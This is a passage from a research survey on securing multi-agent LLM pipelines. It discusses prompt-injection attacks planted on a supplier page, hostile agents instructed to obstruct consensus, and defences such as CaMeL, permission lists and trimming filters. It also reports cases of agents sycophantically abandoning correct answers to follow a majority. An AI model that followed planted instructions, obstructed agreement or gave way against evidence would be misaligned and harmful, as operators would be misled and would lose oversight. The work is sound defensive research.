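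Their solution splits each request into an instruction and data, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. The software refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, with 949 attacked tasks each, the attack success rate was 12.9% with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the split. The guarantee covers systems in which each agent receives instructions from a single parent, but does not yet extend to shared memory or to agents that debate as equals, both of which are present in the price example.

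### The price example with limits in place

In a redesigned pipeline, the reader agent could only fetch web pages and fill in a form, choosing the supplier from a list and entering a date, a currency and a price. Code would reject anything else, so the form could not carry an instruction to add a recipient. The debaters could return only "send", "warn" or "hold". The email tool would take the manager's address from the company's settings and give the sender agent no field for entering another. Even if the planted instruction fooled every agent, the attacker would receive nothing.

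A false price could still get through. CaMeL's guarantee also allows untrusted data to choose between branches already in the plan, including "send". Because the record of origin traces all three votes to the same web page, the company could require a second source, such as a recent invoice, before sending a note about a large price change. It could also hold any note if the price has moved by more than 10% since the day before, whatever the debaters decide. These rules limit the harm from a bad consensus even if nobody detects it. The company could also check each debater's answer before the others see it.

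Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a permission check of this kind. They replaced the agent that approves actions with a compromised one that approved everything. Without protection, the pipeline carried out all 24 unsafe tasks in each of three runs. With signed approvals and an independent list of permitted actions, it carried out none, even with the approving agent still compromised. When they tested the two parts separately against an attacker who had the signing key, the list blocked every unsafe task, while the signatures blocked none. They wrote both the list and the tasks, so the result shows that code can enforce a good list but doesn't show whether a company would write one.

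### The reply from the side of detection

Supporters of detection can answer that limits make agents less useful. If the supplier's page lists a new delivery charge, the manager gets a misleading price because the redesigned form has no field for the charge. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), most defences cannot support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads while working.

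Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) measured the drawbacks of five defences on 15 openly available models, 13 of them small, in *CapLite*. In four of the five, the agent's own model writes the rules or plan that code then enforces. Their own system, CapLite, derives its rules from the tool descriptions and allows an action such as a payment only if the user's request states the recipient and amount.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per task |
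|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

The two most secure systems completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. CapLite also does not restrict the text of messages, so a false price could still reach the manager.

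Stronger models seem to lose less usefulness. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, the split-request version of CaMeL reduced usefulness by an average of about 25 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, but by about 14 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss may also be avoidable, since *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness for another design, Randori.

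Detection can also keep agents from finishing their users' tasks. When Prompt Guard flags a document, the agent loses the document's data along with the attack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that, under one attack, a small model behind this detector finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. Passing doubtful cases to a person takes a lot of staff time in either approach. In MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), an official at the US Department of Agriculture doubts that agencies can keep a person involved at every step.

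Another objection is that a signature shows who sent a message, not whether its content is true or safe. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that a lying agent with its own key "signs its own lie". Ghosh's protocol attaches evidence from a log that the agent cannot write to, such as a record that a test passed. In a benchmark of 712 false messages, the receiver accepted 10, all of which cited something that had really happened but no longer held. In the price example, such a log could prove that the reader agent fetched the supplier's page at nine o'clock, but not that the price on the page was right.

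Paul and Nandy's system also used detection. It monitored for anomalies, and its cleaning step included a classifier that looked for instructions. They did not test signatures and role limits together. If the two effects were independent, the overall success rate with both would be about 17%, and the measures that involve detection would account for the rest of the fall to 3% or 4%.

A detector can also help a system complete more legitimate tasks during an attack. In another of Safin and colleagues' tests, a retrieved document contained a fake approval. The approving agent treated this as suspicious and blocked 49% of legitimate tasks. An extra agent that removed such claims from messages cut this to 7%, while the permission check still stopped every unsafe action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines the approaches more closely by using records of origin as a signal for detection. Simple checks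 on those records settle most cases, and a language model evaluates only the 3.1% of actions that remain ambiguous, which also limits how much of the attacker's text the model reads.

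## Does quick agreement show capitulation?

Suppose that two debaters in the price example answer "send" in the blind round, the third answers "hold", and all three answer "send" one round later. The question may have been easy, so that the third debater would have noticed its own slip on a second reading. A good argument may have persuaded it. Or it may have given way because it was outnumbered. The record of answers is the same in each case, but the explanations predict different patterns across many debates:

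| | Easy question | Good argument | Giving way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who flips | Agents whose blind answer was a slip | Agents on either side that read a better argument | Agents in the minority, above all those with no ally |
| When | On any second look, even alone | Only after reading reasons | As soon as they see the others' answers |
| Towards what | The right answer | The better-supported answer, which a minority may hold | The majority answer, right or wrong |

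### Seven judges and 600 pieces of code

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whether 600 solutions to programming exercises were correct. Running each solution against a full set of tests gave the true answer. The models first judged each solution without seeing one another's verdicts, then had three rounds to revise. In each of these rounds, every model saw the other six verdicts, unnamed and in random order, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each.

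A solution dropped out for good as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict. For the 291 solutions that lasted to the end, the record is:

| Round | Unanimous | Solutions with a 4–3 vote | Verdicts changed since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind round | 39.5% | 10 | |
| First revision | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% |
| Second revision | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% |
| Third revision | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% |

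Nearly all the disagreement disappeared in one round, while majority-vote accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a gain of two correct solutions. Two repeat runs of the first revision produced almost the same rate of unanimity. On 141 mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2%.

The blind majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and the judges had disagreed on 16 of them. After the third revision, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Shu concludes that debate removed a warning sign that had been present in two-thirds of the errors. But disagreement was a weak warning, because the judges had also disagreed on 60% of all 291 solutions. Split verdicts were wrong about 9% of the time and unanimous ones about 7%. A close vote was a better warning across all 600 solutions, where the blind majority was wrong on 35% of 4–3 votes and about 15% of the rest.

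The loss of close votes also makes one kind of outside check ineffective. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. This replacement can change the outcome only if the vote is 4–3. It could correct two of the 291 decisions when applied to the blind votes, but it changed none after the first revision.

In the first revision, 260 of 270 flips (96.3%) went towards the displayed majority. This is consistent with capitulation, but also with judges correcting their own mistakes, because there were only two possible verdicts and the majority was usually right.

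### The same judges without peers

To separate these possibilities, Shu reran the first revision from the same blind verdicts under three other conditions. The judges gave readable verdicts on 280 solutions in every condition.

| What the judge saw | Unanimous solutions | Share of the full debate's increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 121 (43.2%) | |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 219 (78.2%) | 69.0% |
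| No peers, only a request for a careful second look | 234 (83.6%) | 79.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 251 (89.6%) | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons (full debate) | 263 (93.9%) | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared when the judges took a second look without seeing one another's verdicts. They changed about as many verdicts this way as in the full debate, and most of those changes must have been towards the unseen majority for unanimity to rise so far. The 96.3% figure is therefore poor evidence of social pressure. Some judges probably corrected careless mistakes, and some may have fallen back on a leaning that all seven models share, which could make a panel unanimous and wrong without any debate.

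The control shows that most of the agreement would have formed anyway, but these percentages are not the shares of flips due to each cause. A judge that would have changed its verdict alone may still have changed it in the debate because it was outnumbered.

Seeing the real verdicts made 17 more solutions unanimous than the second look did. Adding the reasons made another 12 unanimous, an increase of 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). Even this increase may not come from persuasion, because the reasons also made the prompt longer and Shu did not test irrelevant text of the same length.

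The random verdicts are harder to interpret. Shu found that 89.5% of flips in this condition went towards the random majority, and took this as a sign that judges follow whatever verdicts they see. However, each random verdict was "correct" with probability 0.82. When six such verdicts have a majority, it is "correct" about 99% of the time, so a general drift towards "correct" would give nearly the same result. The better evidence is that random verdicts produced less agreement than no verdicts, which suggests that they misled some judges.

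Some judges clearly capitulated. Seven panels went from a split vote to a unanimous wrong one. In one of them, a judge that had found a real bug withdrew its objection without citing anything in the code. Its stated reason was that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

The judges also differed greatly in how often they changed their verdicts. On the same solutions, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. The ranking of the seven models stayed almost the same when the verdicts were random. An operator who sets an alarm on verdict changes would need a separate threshold for each model.

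### Unreadable answers

The 291 solutions with complete records are the easier half of the 600. At the first revision, 277 solutions dropped out because a reply was unreadable. Of these, 31.1% had a 4–3 blind vote, compared with 3.7% of those that stayed. The blind majority was right on 70.8% of the solutions that dropped out and 92.0% of those that stayed.

Comparing the blind round on all 600 solutions with the first revision on the solutions that remained would exaggerate the rise in unanimity by about 13 percentage points. Shu avoids this by following the same solutions throughout, but the results then provide little evidence about the contested half. Doubao-Seed-1.6 contributed to 256 of the 277 failures. Excluding it gave the same pattern, but the set of complete records grew only from 291 to 298, so this check also misses the contested half.

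An operator could treat unreadable replies as an alarm. This would flag 277 solutions, including about 81 of the blind panel's 107 errors, for a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Of the alarms, 29% would be correct. Flagging 277 solutions at random would catch 46% of the errors. The signal takes no extra work to collect, but most of it comes from one model's formatting failures and might disappear with a different panel.

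Missing reasoning may be another sign of capitulation. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), 5.0% of agents in groups that agreed after a standard debate had given no reasoning steps that a program could extract. The figure was 0.3% when each agent had to name a ground for its claim. The paper treats an answer without steps as a sign of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing to please. But an agent might also leave out its reasoning because the others have already given it.

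### Sorting flips by what caused them

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, applied a similar control to each agent. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions without seeing one another's answers. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again three separate times, always starting from its first answer: once after reconsidering alone, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each question.

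| What it took to change the answer | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| The others' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| The others' reasoning as well | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and 143 cases fit none of these groups. The middle row shows what Hao and colleagues call strict conformity, in which the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it. This happened in 29.3% of the cases where the agent had kept its answer when alone. A monitor that counted every flip after agents saw the others' answers would have found 2,436, of which only 960 meet the strict definition.

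Strict conformity corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled, so it is not necessarily harmful. The flips that needed reasoning did no better, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. That difference could be chance, but it does not support the idea that flips based on arguments are the ones that improve accuracy. The majority vote was equally accurate after a second look and after a full exchange of reasoning.

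Whether conformity helps depends largely on which answers an agent's peers hold. Of the agents that were wrong and held firm alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer. Among agents whose own answers had equal support, Hao and colleagues found that those that could adopt a right answer did so 33.1% of the time, while those that started out right adopted a wrong one 24.4% of the time. The agents could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, even without seeing reasons. They were also very sensitive to how many peers held an answer. In a constructed test with four peers, accuracy was 14.0% when one peer was right, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

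Reasons can also lead an agent to capitulate. In a further test, a single peer gave a wrong answer on 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to accept it:

| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
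| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o was more likely to give way to text that only looked like reasoning than to a bare claim, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less likely to. An agent that changes its answer only after reading reasons may therefore still be capitulating.

The wording of a no-peer control also affects how often a model changes its answers. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Shu's control asked for a careful second look, so the request itself may have caused part of the convergence. Without peers, some models change their answers far more often than others. On the exam questions where its agents disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

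### Debates in which peers matter more

A second look does not always lead agents to agree. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three copies of a small model with the same number of rounds of separate reflection. On questions where the copies initially disagreed, 94% to 99% of groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% after reflection. In Shu's matched set, at least 71% of the split panels were unanimous after a second look, and at least 89% after the debate.

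The difference may come from the tasks. Judges who revise separately will often reach the same verdict when only two are possible, whereas many of the questions in Batra and colleagues' tests had more options. The studies also used different models, and neither varied these factors one at a time. An operator therefore has to measure how much of the convergence in its own system is due to peers.

Debate also made unanimous wrong answers more common than reflection did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points depending on the model. Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as a number of effective voters,

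n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question. Three independent agents count as three voters, and three agents that are always right or wrong together count as one. After twelve rounds on the contested questions, n was between 1.02 and 1.07 for debate and between 1.70 and 2.10 for reflection. Three debaters who all answer "send" may thus be worth little more than one. This doesn't mean that they gave way, because a sound argument that convinced everyone would also bring n down to 1.

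In the same study, Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them choose an option before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer, 48.5% to 65.4% already chose the new one at this point, compared with 12.6% to 35.4% in the reflection condition. An agent may therefore decide to change its answer before it writes its explanation, which is a problem for monitors that use a judge model to grade such explanations.

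These agents had already read their peers' arguments, so an early decision may still be a considered one. With Qwen3.5-9B, showing the agent only a peer's answer multiplied the odds of that answer over the agent's own by about 1.8, while showing it the peer's reasoning without the final answer multiplied them by about 3.7.

Peers can also reduce agreement, so a lack of quick agreement doesn't guarantee that agents are holding on to good answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten copies of a small model on hard arithmetic problems and measured the share of agents that gave the team's most common answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 83.5% after debate and 73.0% after separate self-correction. With Ministral-3-8B, debate lowered it from 55.2% to 42.3%, and agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time after reading their peers. In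 *The Consistency Illusion*, one round of standard debate raised the share of questions with no majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one of its two question sets.

### Measures of sycophancy between agents

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy in a debate as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. They propose three measures:

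- The *disagreement collapse rate* covers debates that begin with disagreement and at least one right answer. It is the share of these that fail to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer.
- The *negative agreement rate* is how often an agent abandons a right answer during a disagreement.
- The *sycophancy score* runs from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for a pure echo. GPT-5-mini assigns it after reading the messages.

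The highest collapse rate was 86.4%, for two copies of Llama 3.3 70B on everyday-knowledge questions. This rate cannot show whether agents gave way, because it also counts debates that stay split. If one debater answers "hold" and the other answers "send" to the end, the debate counts the same as one in which both settle on the wrong answer.

On everyday-knowledge questions, the negative agreement rate and the sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.902 across the tested groups. Yao and colleagues infer that agents abandon right answers mostly through superficial agreement. But the two measures overlap, because GPT-5-mini, which scores sycophancy, is instructed to look for agents that drop their own answer for a peer's. The study also had no control without peers. It would help to know whether agents that switched from wrong to right scored just as high.

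Changing the agents' prompts gives more direct evidence. Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker". When two copies of Qwen3-32B debated everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%, and it was lowest when both were extreme peacemakers. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations of prompts was 5.9 points, in debates between Llama and Qwen on exam questions. Comparing only the best and worst of dozens of combinations exaggerates such gaps, so agreeableness seems to reduce accuracy only slightly here.

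Wynn and colleagues counted how often agents flipped their answers over two revisions and found more flips from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents most often abandoned a right answer when no other agent shared it, as capitulation would predict. But an isolated right answer may also be a lucky guess on a hard question, and the agent might have dropped it on reconsidering, even without seeing the other answers. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reduce these flips, and in many cases increased them. This suggests that a wish to please is not the whole explanation, though a payoff promised in a prompt may be too weak an incentive to test this.

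All of these measures need the agent's actual choice, because its words can mislead. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), newer models, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, debated 50 questions of political and social opinion. When prompts asked for a friendly tone, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% when prompts asked for a hostile tone. Yet agents ended with the option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. A monitor that searched for phrases such as "I agree" would have reported widespread capitulation when there was almost none. These questions have no right answer, so the result does not show that the same models would keep their answers on questions of fact.

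### Whether lasting agreement is better agreement

If agents agreed too hastily, further discussion might expose the mistake. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Llama 3.3 70B that judged whether a passage supported an answer to a search query. The researchers assigned one copy the initial view that it did and the other the opposite view. In 651 cases where the copies agreed after one round, the researchers made them continue to round 5.

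| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still in agreement | 100% | 96.5% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| Wrong agreements | 5.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

About 96% of the early agreements lasted, but the share that were wrong was the same at the end as at the beginning. This is unsurprising, because once all agents agree, each reads only messages that support its own answer. In Shu's panels, the judges changed only 2 of 2,037 verdicts in the last revision, even though 22 majorities were wrong.

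Early agreement was still informative. When the two agents agreed within two rounds, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages) was 95.2%, compared with 73.9% for a single agent judging alone. In the pilot by Xu and colleagues, accuracy also rose with unanimity over the first rounds. Quick agreement can accompany good answers, but how long it lasts adds little information.

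### Logs and experiments that could separate the explanations

An operator cannot tell these explanations apart using a log that keeps only the final answers. The operator also needs every agent's blind answer and, for each flip, the answers the agent had just seen. The log should record unreadable replies as outcomes instead of leaving out the debates that contain them.

The other requirement is a control without peers, which an operator can run on a sample. Suppose 40 of the company's 200 daily debates begin with a lone dissenter, and 36 of these dissenters join the majority. The company could show each of the 36 its blind answer, without the other messages, and ask it to answer again using the wording of the debate prompt. If 28 switch to the majority's answer without seeing it, the company can check the other 8 transcripts for capitulation. Because answers vary by chance, the company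 should repeat the control a few times before trusting the result for any one debate.

Even then, we could not tell from the log whether a good argument persuaded those 8 dissenters or they simply gave in. An experiment could settle this by varying the majority agents see and the quality of the argument separately. Agents would start from the same blind answers, and then some would see a majority for the right answer and others a majority for a wrong one. Within each group, the opposing side would present a sound argument, an unsound one of the same length, or none. Hao and colleagues came close to this design, but in their test of arguments the peer always defended a wrong answer.

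If arguments persuade agents, a sound argument should change more answers than an unsound one, even when only a minority makes it. If agents are capitulating, they should follow the displayed majority, and soundness should make little difference. Detecting a 10-point gap between sound and unsound arguments would take about 400 cases per condition. The questions should have more than two options, so that agents can change their answers without joining the majority. The test should also include current leading models, since most of this evidence comes from small or older ones.

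## Does a long debate show that deliberation has stalled?

Suppose that the three debaters in the price example reach a cap of five rounds, counting the blind round, and still disagree. The number 5 alone does not show whether they were stuck. At least six things can keep a debate going, and most of them leave a different pattern in the answers:

| Why the debate continues | Pattern in the record of answers |
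|---|---|
| The question is hard | Answers change, and rejected options do not return |
| Oscillation | Agents go back to answers they gave up earlier |
| Drift from the question | Agents settle on an answer, then change it while arguing about something else |
| Repetition | Every agent keeps its answer and gives the same reasons again |
| Nobody ends the debate | All the answers agree, but the rounds continue |
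| Obstruction | Most agents converge, while one stays away from wherever they are heading |

Some stopping rules detect these patterns directly. In addition to its counter for swapped answers, *HCP-MAD* has a similar counter that goes up each time two agents repeat their own answers and still disagree. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), a jury simulation, ends the discussion after three votes in a row in which no juror changes sides.

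When a rule ends debates once votes stop changing, stalled debates are shorter. GPT-4o juries stopped after an average of 44 to 64 turns, depending on the conditions, because their votes soon stopped changing. Juries running Llama-4-Scout changed their votes for longer and took 60 to 72 turns. Both ranges were far below the limit of 150 turns. An operator therefore has to know what ended a debate to interpret its round count.

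### A game with nothing to argue about

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether agents can agree on a number when they have no preference among the numbers. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposes a number with a short public explanation, sees all the other proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The 50 rounds include the first, in which no agent has yet seen another's proposal.

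A run counts as valid agreement if all the honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it. If everyone adopted the lowest number on the table, the agents could finish in two rounds. Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running two small Qwen3 models often failed to finish at all:

| Runs with no hostile agent | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| All runs | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
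| Qwen3-14B, with a warning that hostile agents may be present | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the other prompt | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most of the failures were timeouts. Berdoz and colleagues report 600 runs, but 25 runs of each of the 12 set-ups (two models, three group sizes and two prompts) make 300. The difference between the models is far too large to be chance with either total. The difference between groups of 4 and 16 would be of borderline statistical significance with only 300 runs.

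The other prompt, as printed, assures the agents that all of them are honest and adds "trust them!", although the paper describes it as leaving out any mention of hostile agents. The test therefore compares a warning with a reassurance, and without a neutral prompt it can't show which of the two made the difference. Either way, a line about compromised agents in the instructions can change the normal cap rate.

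The normal level also depends on the model. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) tested seven models in a different game, where networked agents have competing incentives. The open models reached consensus only if they could message the whole group or began with a majority. GPT-5.6 Sol reached it by messaging only neighbours, partly because its messages included more information about its neighbours' positions. Groups usually either agreed by round 30 or plateaued, so a cap of 50 rounds would mostly have added waiting time for these groups.

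A debate can also time out after the agents have agreed. In the number game, the agents might all hold 24, but the game would still time out if too few of them voted to stop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a similar fault in single agents, a "termination miss", in which an agent continues to reason or call tools after giving its final answer. The stopping test can also be at fault, as in Morandi's experiment on MMLU, where 99.5% of debates reached the cap although the agents mostly agreed.

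### What a timeout reveals about a hostile agent

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one hostile agent sharply reduced the rate of agreement. Groups that failed usually ran out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid number. A rise in timeouts could therefore indicate that someone has compromised an agent, and an operator could notice it without reading the messages.

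The voting rule made obstruction easier because ending the game required votes from two-thirds of all agents, including the hostile ones. With eight honest agents and one hostile one, six votes end the game, so the honest agents can still end it if two of them hesitate. With eight honest agents and three or four hostile ones, ending the game takes eight votes. If the hostile agents vote to continue, one hesitant honest agent is enough to keep the game going.

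The attackers also had instructions to cause this kind of failure. They were told to prevent agreement, were advised that voting to continue was usually best, and won if the debate timed out without agreement. An attacker who plants an instruction on a supplier's page instead wants the debaters to choose "send". In the debate about the "appeal to joy" fallacy, three attackers promoting a wrong answer had unanimous support after two revisions. Round counts might therefore expose an attacker who tries to prevent agreement, but an attacker who persuades the others would make the debate look unusually smooth.

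Even for sabotage, a timeout is weak evidence because debates among honest agents often time out too. Suppose that 40% of clean debates time out, roughly the failure rate of Qwen3-14B with the warning, and that every debate with a hostile agent times out. If 1 debate in 1,000 had a hostile agent, only about 1 timeout in 400 would involve a hostile agent. In the price example, where 5% of debates normally reach the cap, the figure would be about 1 in 50. At that rate, an operator could use timeouts to decide which transcripts to read first, but not to justify suspending an agent.

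### Removing extreme proposals

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game without the vote. In each round, 15 honest agents running a small Llama model saw the previous round's numbers and proposed new ones. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers checked whether all 15 held the same number. Because the agents could not vote to stop, a failure could only mean that they had not agreed.

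A classical result in distributed computing applies to such groups. If N is the total number of agents and B the number of hostile ones, a method that guarantees agreement exists when

N ≥ 3B + 1.

Fifteen honest agents should therefore be able to withstand seven hostile ones, for a total of 22. The theorem guarantees that a suitable method exists, not that language models will find it, and these agents failed with far fewer opponents. More rounds did not rescue them. The table gives the number of trials out of 10 that ended in agreement:

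| Rounds | No hostile agents | 2 hostile | 6 hostile | 9 hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A filter from the same classical theory did restore agreement. Before an honest agent sees the proposals, a program sorts them and removes the B lowest and the B highest. If the proposals were 2, 21, 23, 24, 26 and 49 and B were 1, the agent would see only 21, 23, 24 and 26. With the filter, the groups agreed in about 100% of trials, even when there were more hostile agents than the theorem allows for.

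An operator rarely knows B, so Anand and Pappas also tried removing six numbers from each end regardless of how many agents were hostile. With this filter, groups agreed 10 times out of 10 with zero, two or four hostile agents, compared with 6, 3 and 2 times out of 10 without it. Stray proposals from honest agents had apparently also prevented some groups from agreeing. Therefore, if a stalled group reaches agreement after an operator turns on such a filter, this doesn't prove that the group contained an attacker.

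The test favoured the filter, because the attackers were told to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes the most extreme values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stayed among the honest values could get past it. In a network where not every agent heard from every other, the groups agreed most of the time against up to four attackers even without the filter, and filtering added little.

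The filter is harder to apply to a real debate than to a number game, because it needs answers that a program can sort and because a debate can reach a wrong answer. The options in the price example can be ordered from "send" through "warn" to "hold". If the debaters answer "send", "send" and "hold", removing one answer from each end leaves a single "send". The debate would end sooner, but the filter would have removed the vote of the only debater who noticed the impossible figure.

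### Length and correctness in 7,300 debates

Testing whether long debates end in worse answers requires questions with known answers. For *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 7,300 debates at Virginia Tech on finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming. The groups had three to seven agents, all running openly available models. Most tasks allowed up to five rounds, including the blind first round, and a standard debate ended once all the answers matched.

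Debates that ended after the blind round gave the right answer 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer ones. The paper describes 21.8% as the one-round debates' share of all correct outcomes and 4.7% as their share of all wrong ones. But these figures and the matching ones for longer debates, 34.1% and 39.4%, add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all debates. On that reading, 44.1% of debates ended wrong, but the paper's totals, 3,543 wrong out of 7,300, give 48.5%.

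According to the accuracy figures for each set-up, 44.2% of the 5,800 debates on the six non-programming question sets were wrong. The figures on length therefore seem to leave out the 1,500 programming debates, about two-thirds of which failed. With those included, 332 of roughly 1,770 one-round debates were wrong, as were 3,211 of roughly 5,530 longer ones. That makes 81% of the one-round debates right and 42% of the longer ones, a slightly wider gap than before the correction.

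This gap does not show that the additional rounds did any damage. A debate ends after one round when all the agents separately gave the same answer, which happens more often on easy questions. The agents disagreed in the longer debates, and many of these would have ended badly however long they lasted.

Comparing the majority in the blind round with the final answer is more informative. Across the six question sets, 20.7% of debates were corrections, in which the initial majority was wrong and the final answer was right. Only 3.6% were collapses, in which the reverse happened. The medical questions account for much of this difference, with corrections in 56% of debates, perhaps because so many agents first answered "unknown". Without them, about 15% of debates were corrections and 4% were collapses. An operator who stopped every non-medical debate after the blind round and took the majority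 answer would have lost nearly four right answers for each one saved.

Ethics was the exception, where 12.3% of debates collapsed and only 3.3% were corrections. None of these groups had a control without peers, and some agents might have corrected themselves on a second look anyway, as the judges in Shu's experiment often did.

Oscillation is a better warning sign than length, though not a strong one. Pitre, Hou and colleagues found it in 28.7% of failed debates that went beyond one round and in 14.4% of successful ones. The true difference may be smaller, because the model that labelled the failed debates was given a prompt written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while the prompt for the successful ones did not state the outcome. There were only 5 cases of outright refusal to revise in 3,211 failed debates.

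Missing answers may also have lengthened many of these debates. At least one agent answered "unknown" or left its answer blank in 46.3% of them, and one missing answer is enough to prevent unanimity. On the medical questions, an agent that gave no answer in one round also gave none in the next round 89.3% of the time. A debate can therefore run to the cap even if every agent that answers agrees.

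### Hard questions take more rounds

Differences between question sets also suggest that difficulty makes debates longer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how long GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 took to converge. The average was 2.0 rounds on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, 2.3 on the MMLU exam and 4.1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students. A cap of four rounds would have been generous for GSM8K but too low for much of AIME, and an alarm set at four rounds would mostly have flagged AIME problems.

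In a related test, agents changed many answers on the hard problems, and the changes helped. After reading other agents' work, a small Llama model changed its answer on 70 of 90 AIME problems, and its accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%. DeepSeek-R1 changed 10 answers, and its accuracy rose from 70% to 72%. The small model may have just adopted a stronger model's answers. That still helped it reach right answers, but a monitor that counted answer changes would have classed it as instability.

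Elapsed time is an even worse sign of stalling than the number of rounds. On AIME, the slowest of the three models typically took 370.6 seconds per round and the fastest took 5.8. A half-hour debate may have had only five rounds, with most of the time spent waiting for the slowest model.

Agents sometimes need several rounds of discussion to coordinate, so cutting discussion short to save money can cause a stall. In *DPBench* (2026), agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash compete for shared forks and get stuck if they all reach for the same side. Without discussion, they deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs. One round of messages did not solve the problem, but with three rounds, none of the 20 runs deadlocked. Five rounds were no better than three.

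A question may also be hard because the agents lack a fact that further discussion cannot supply. On two sets of questions that require combining several pieces of information, Pitre, Hou and colleagues found that retrieving relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce it.

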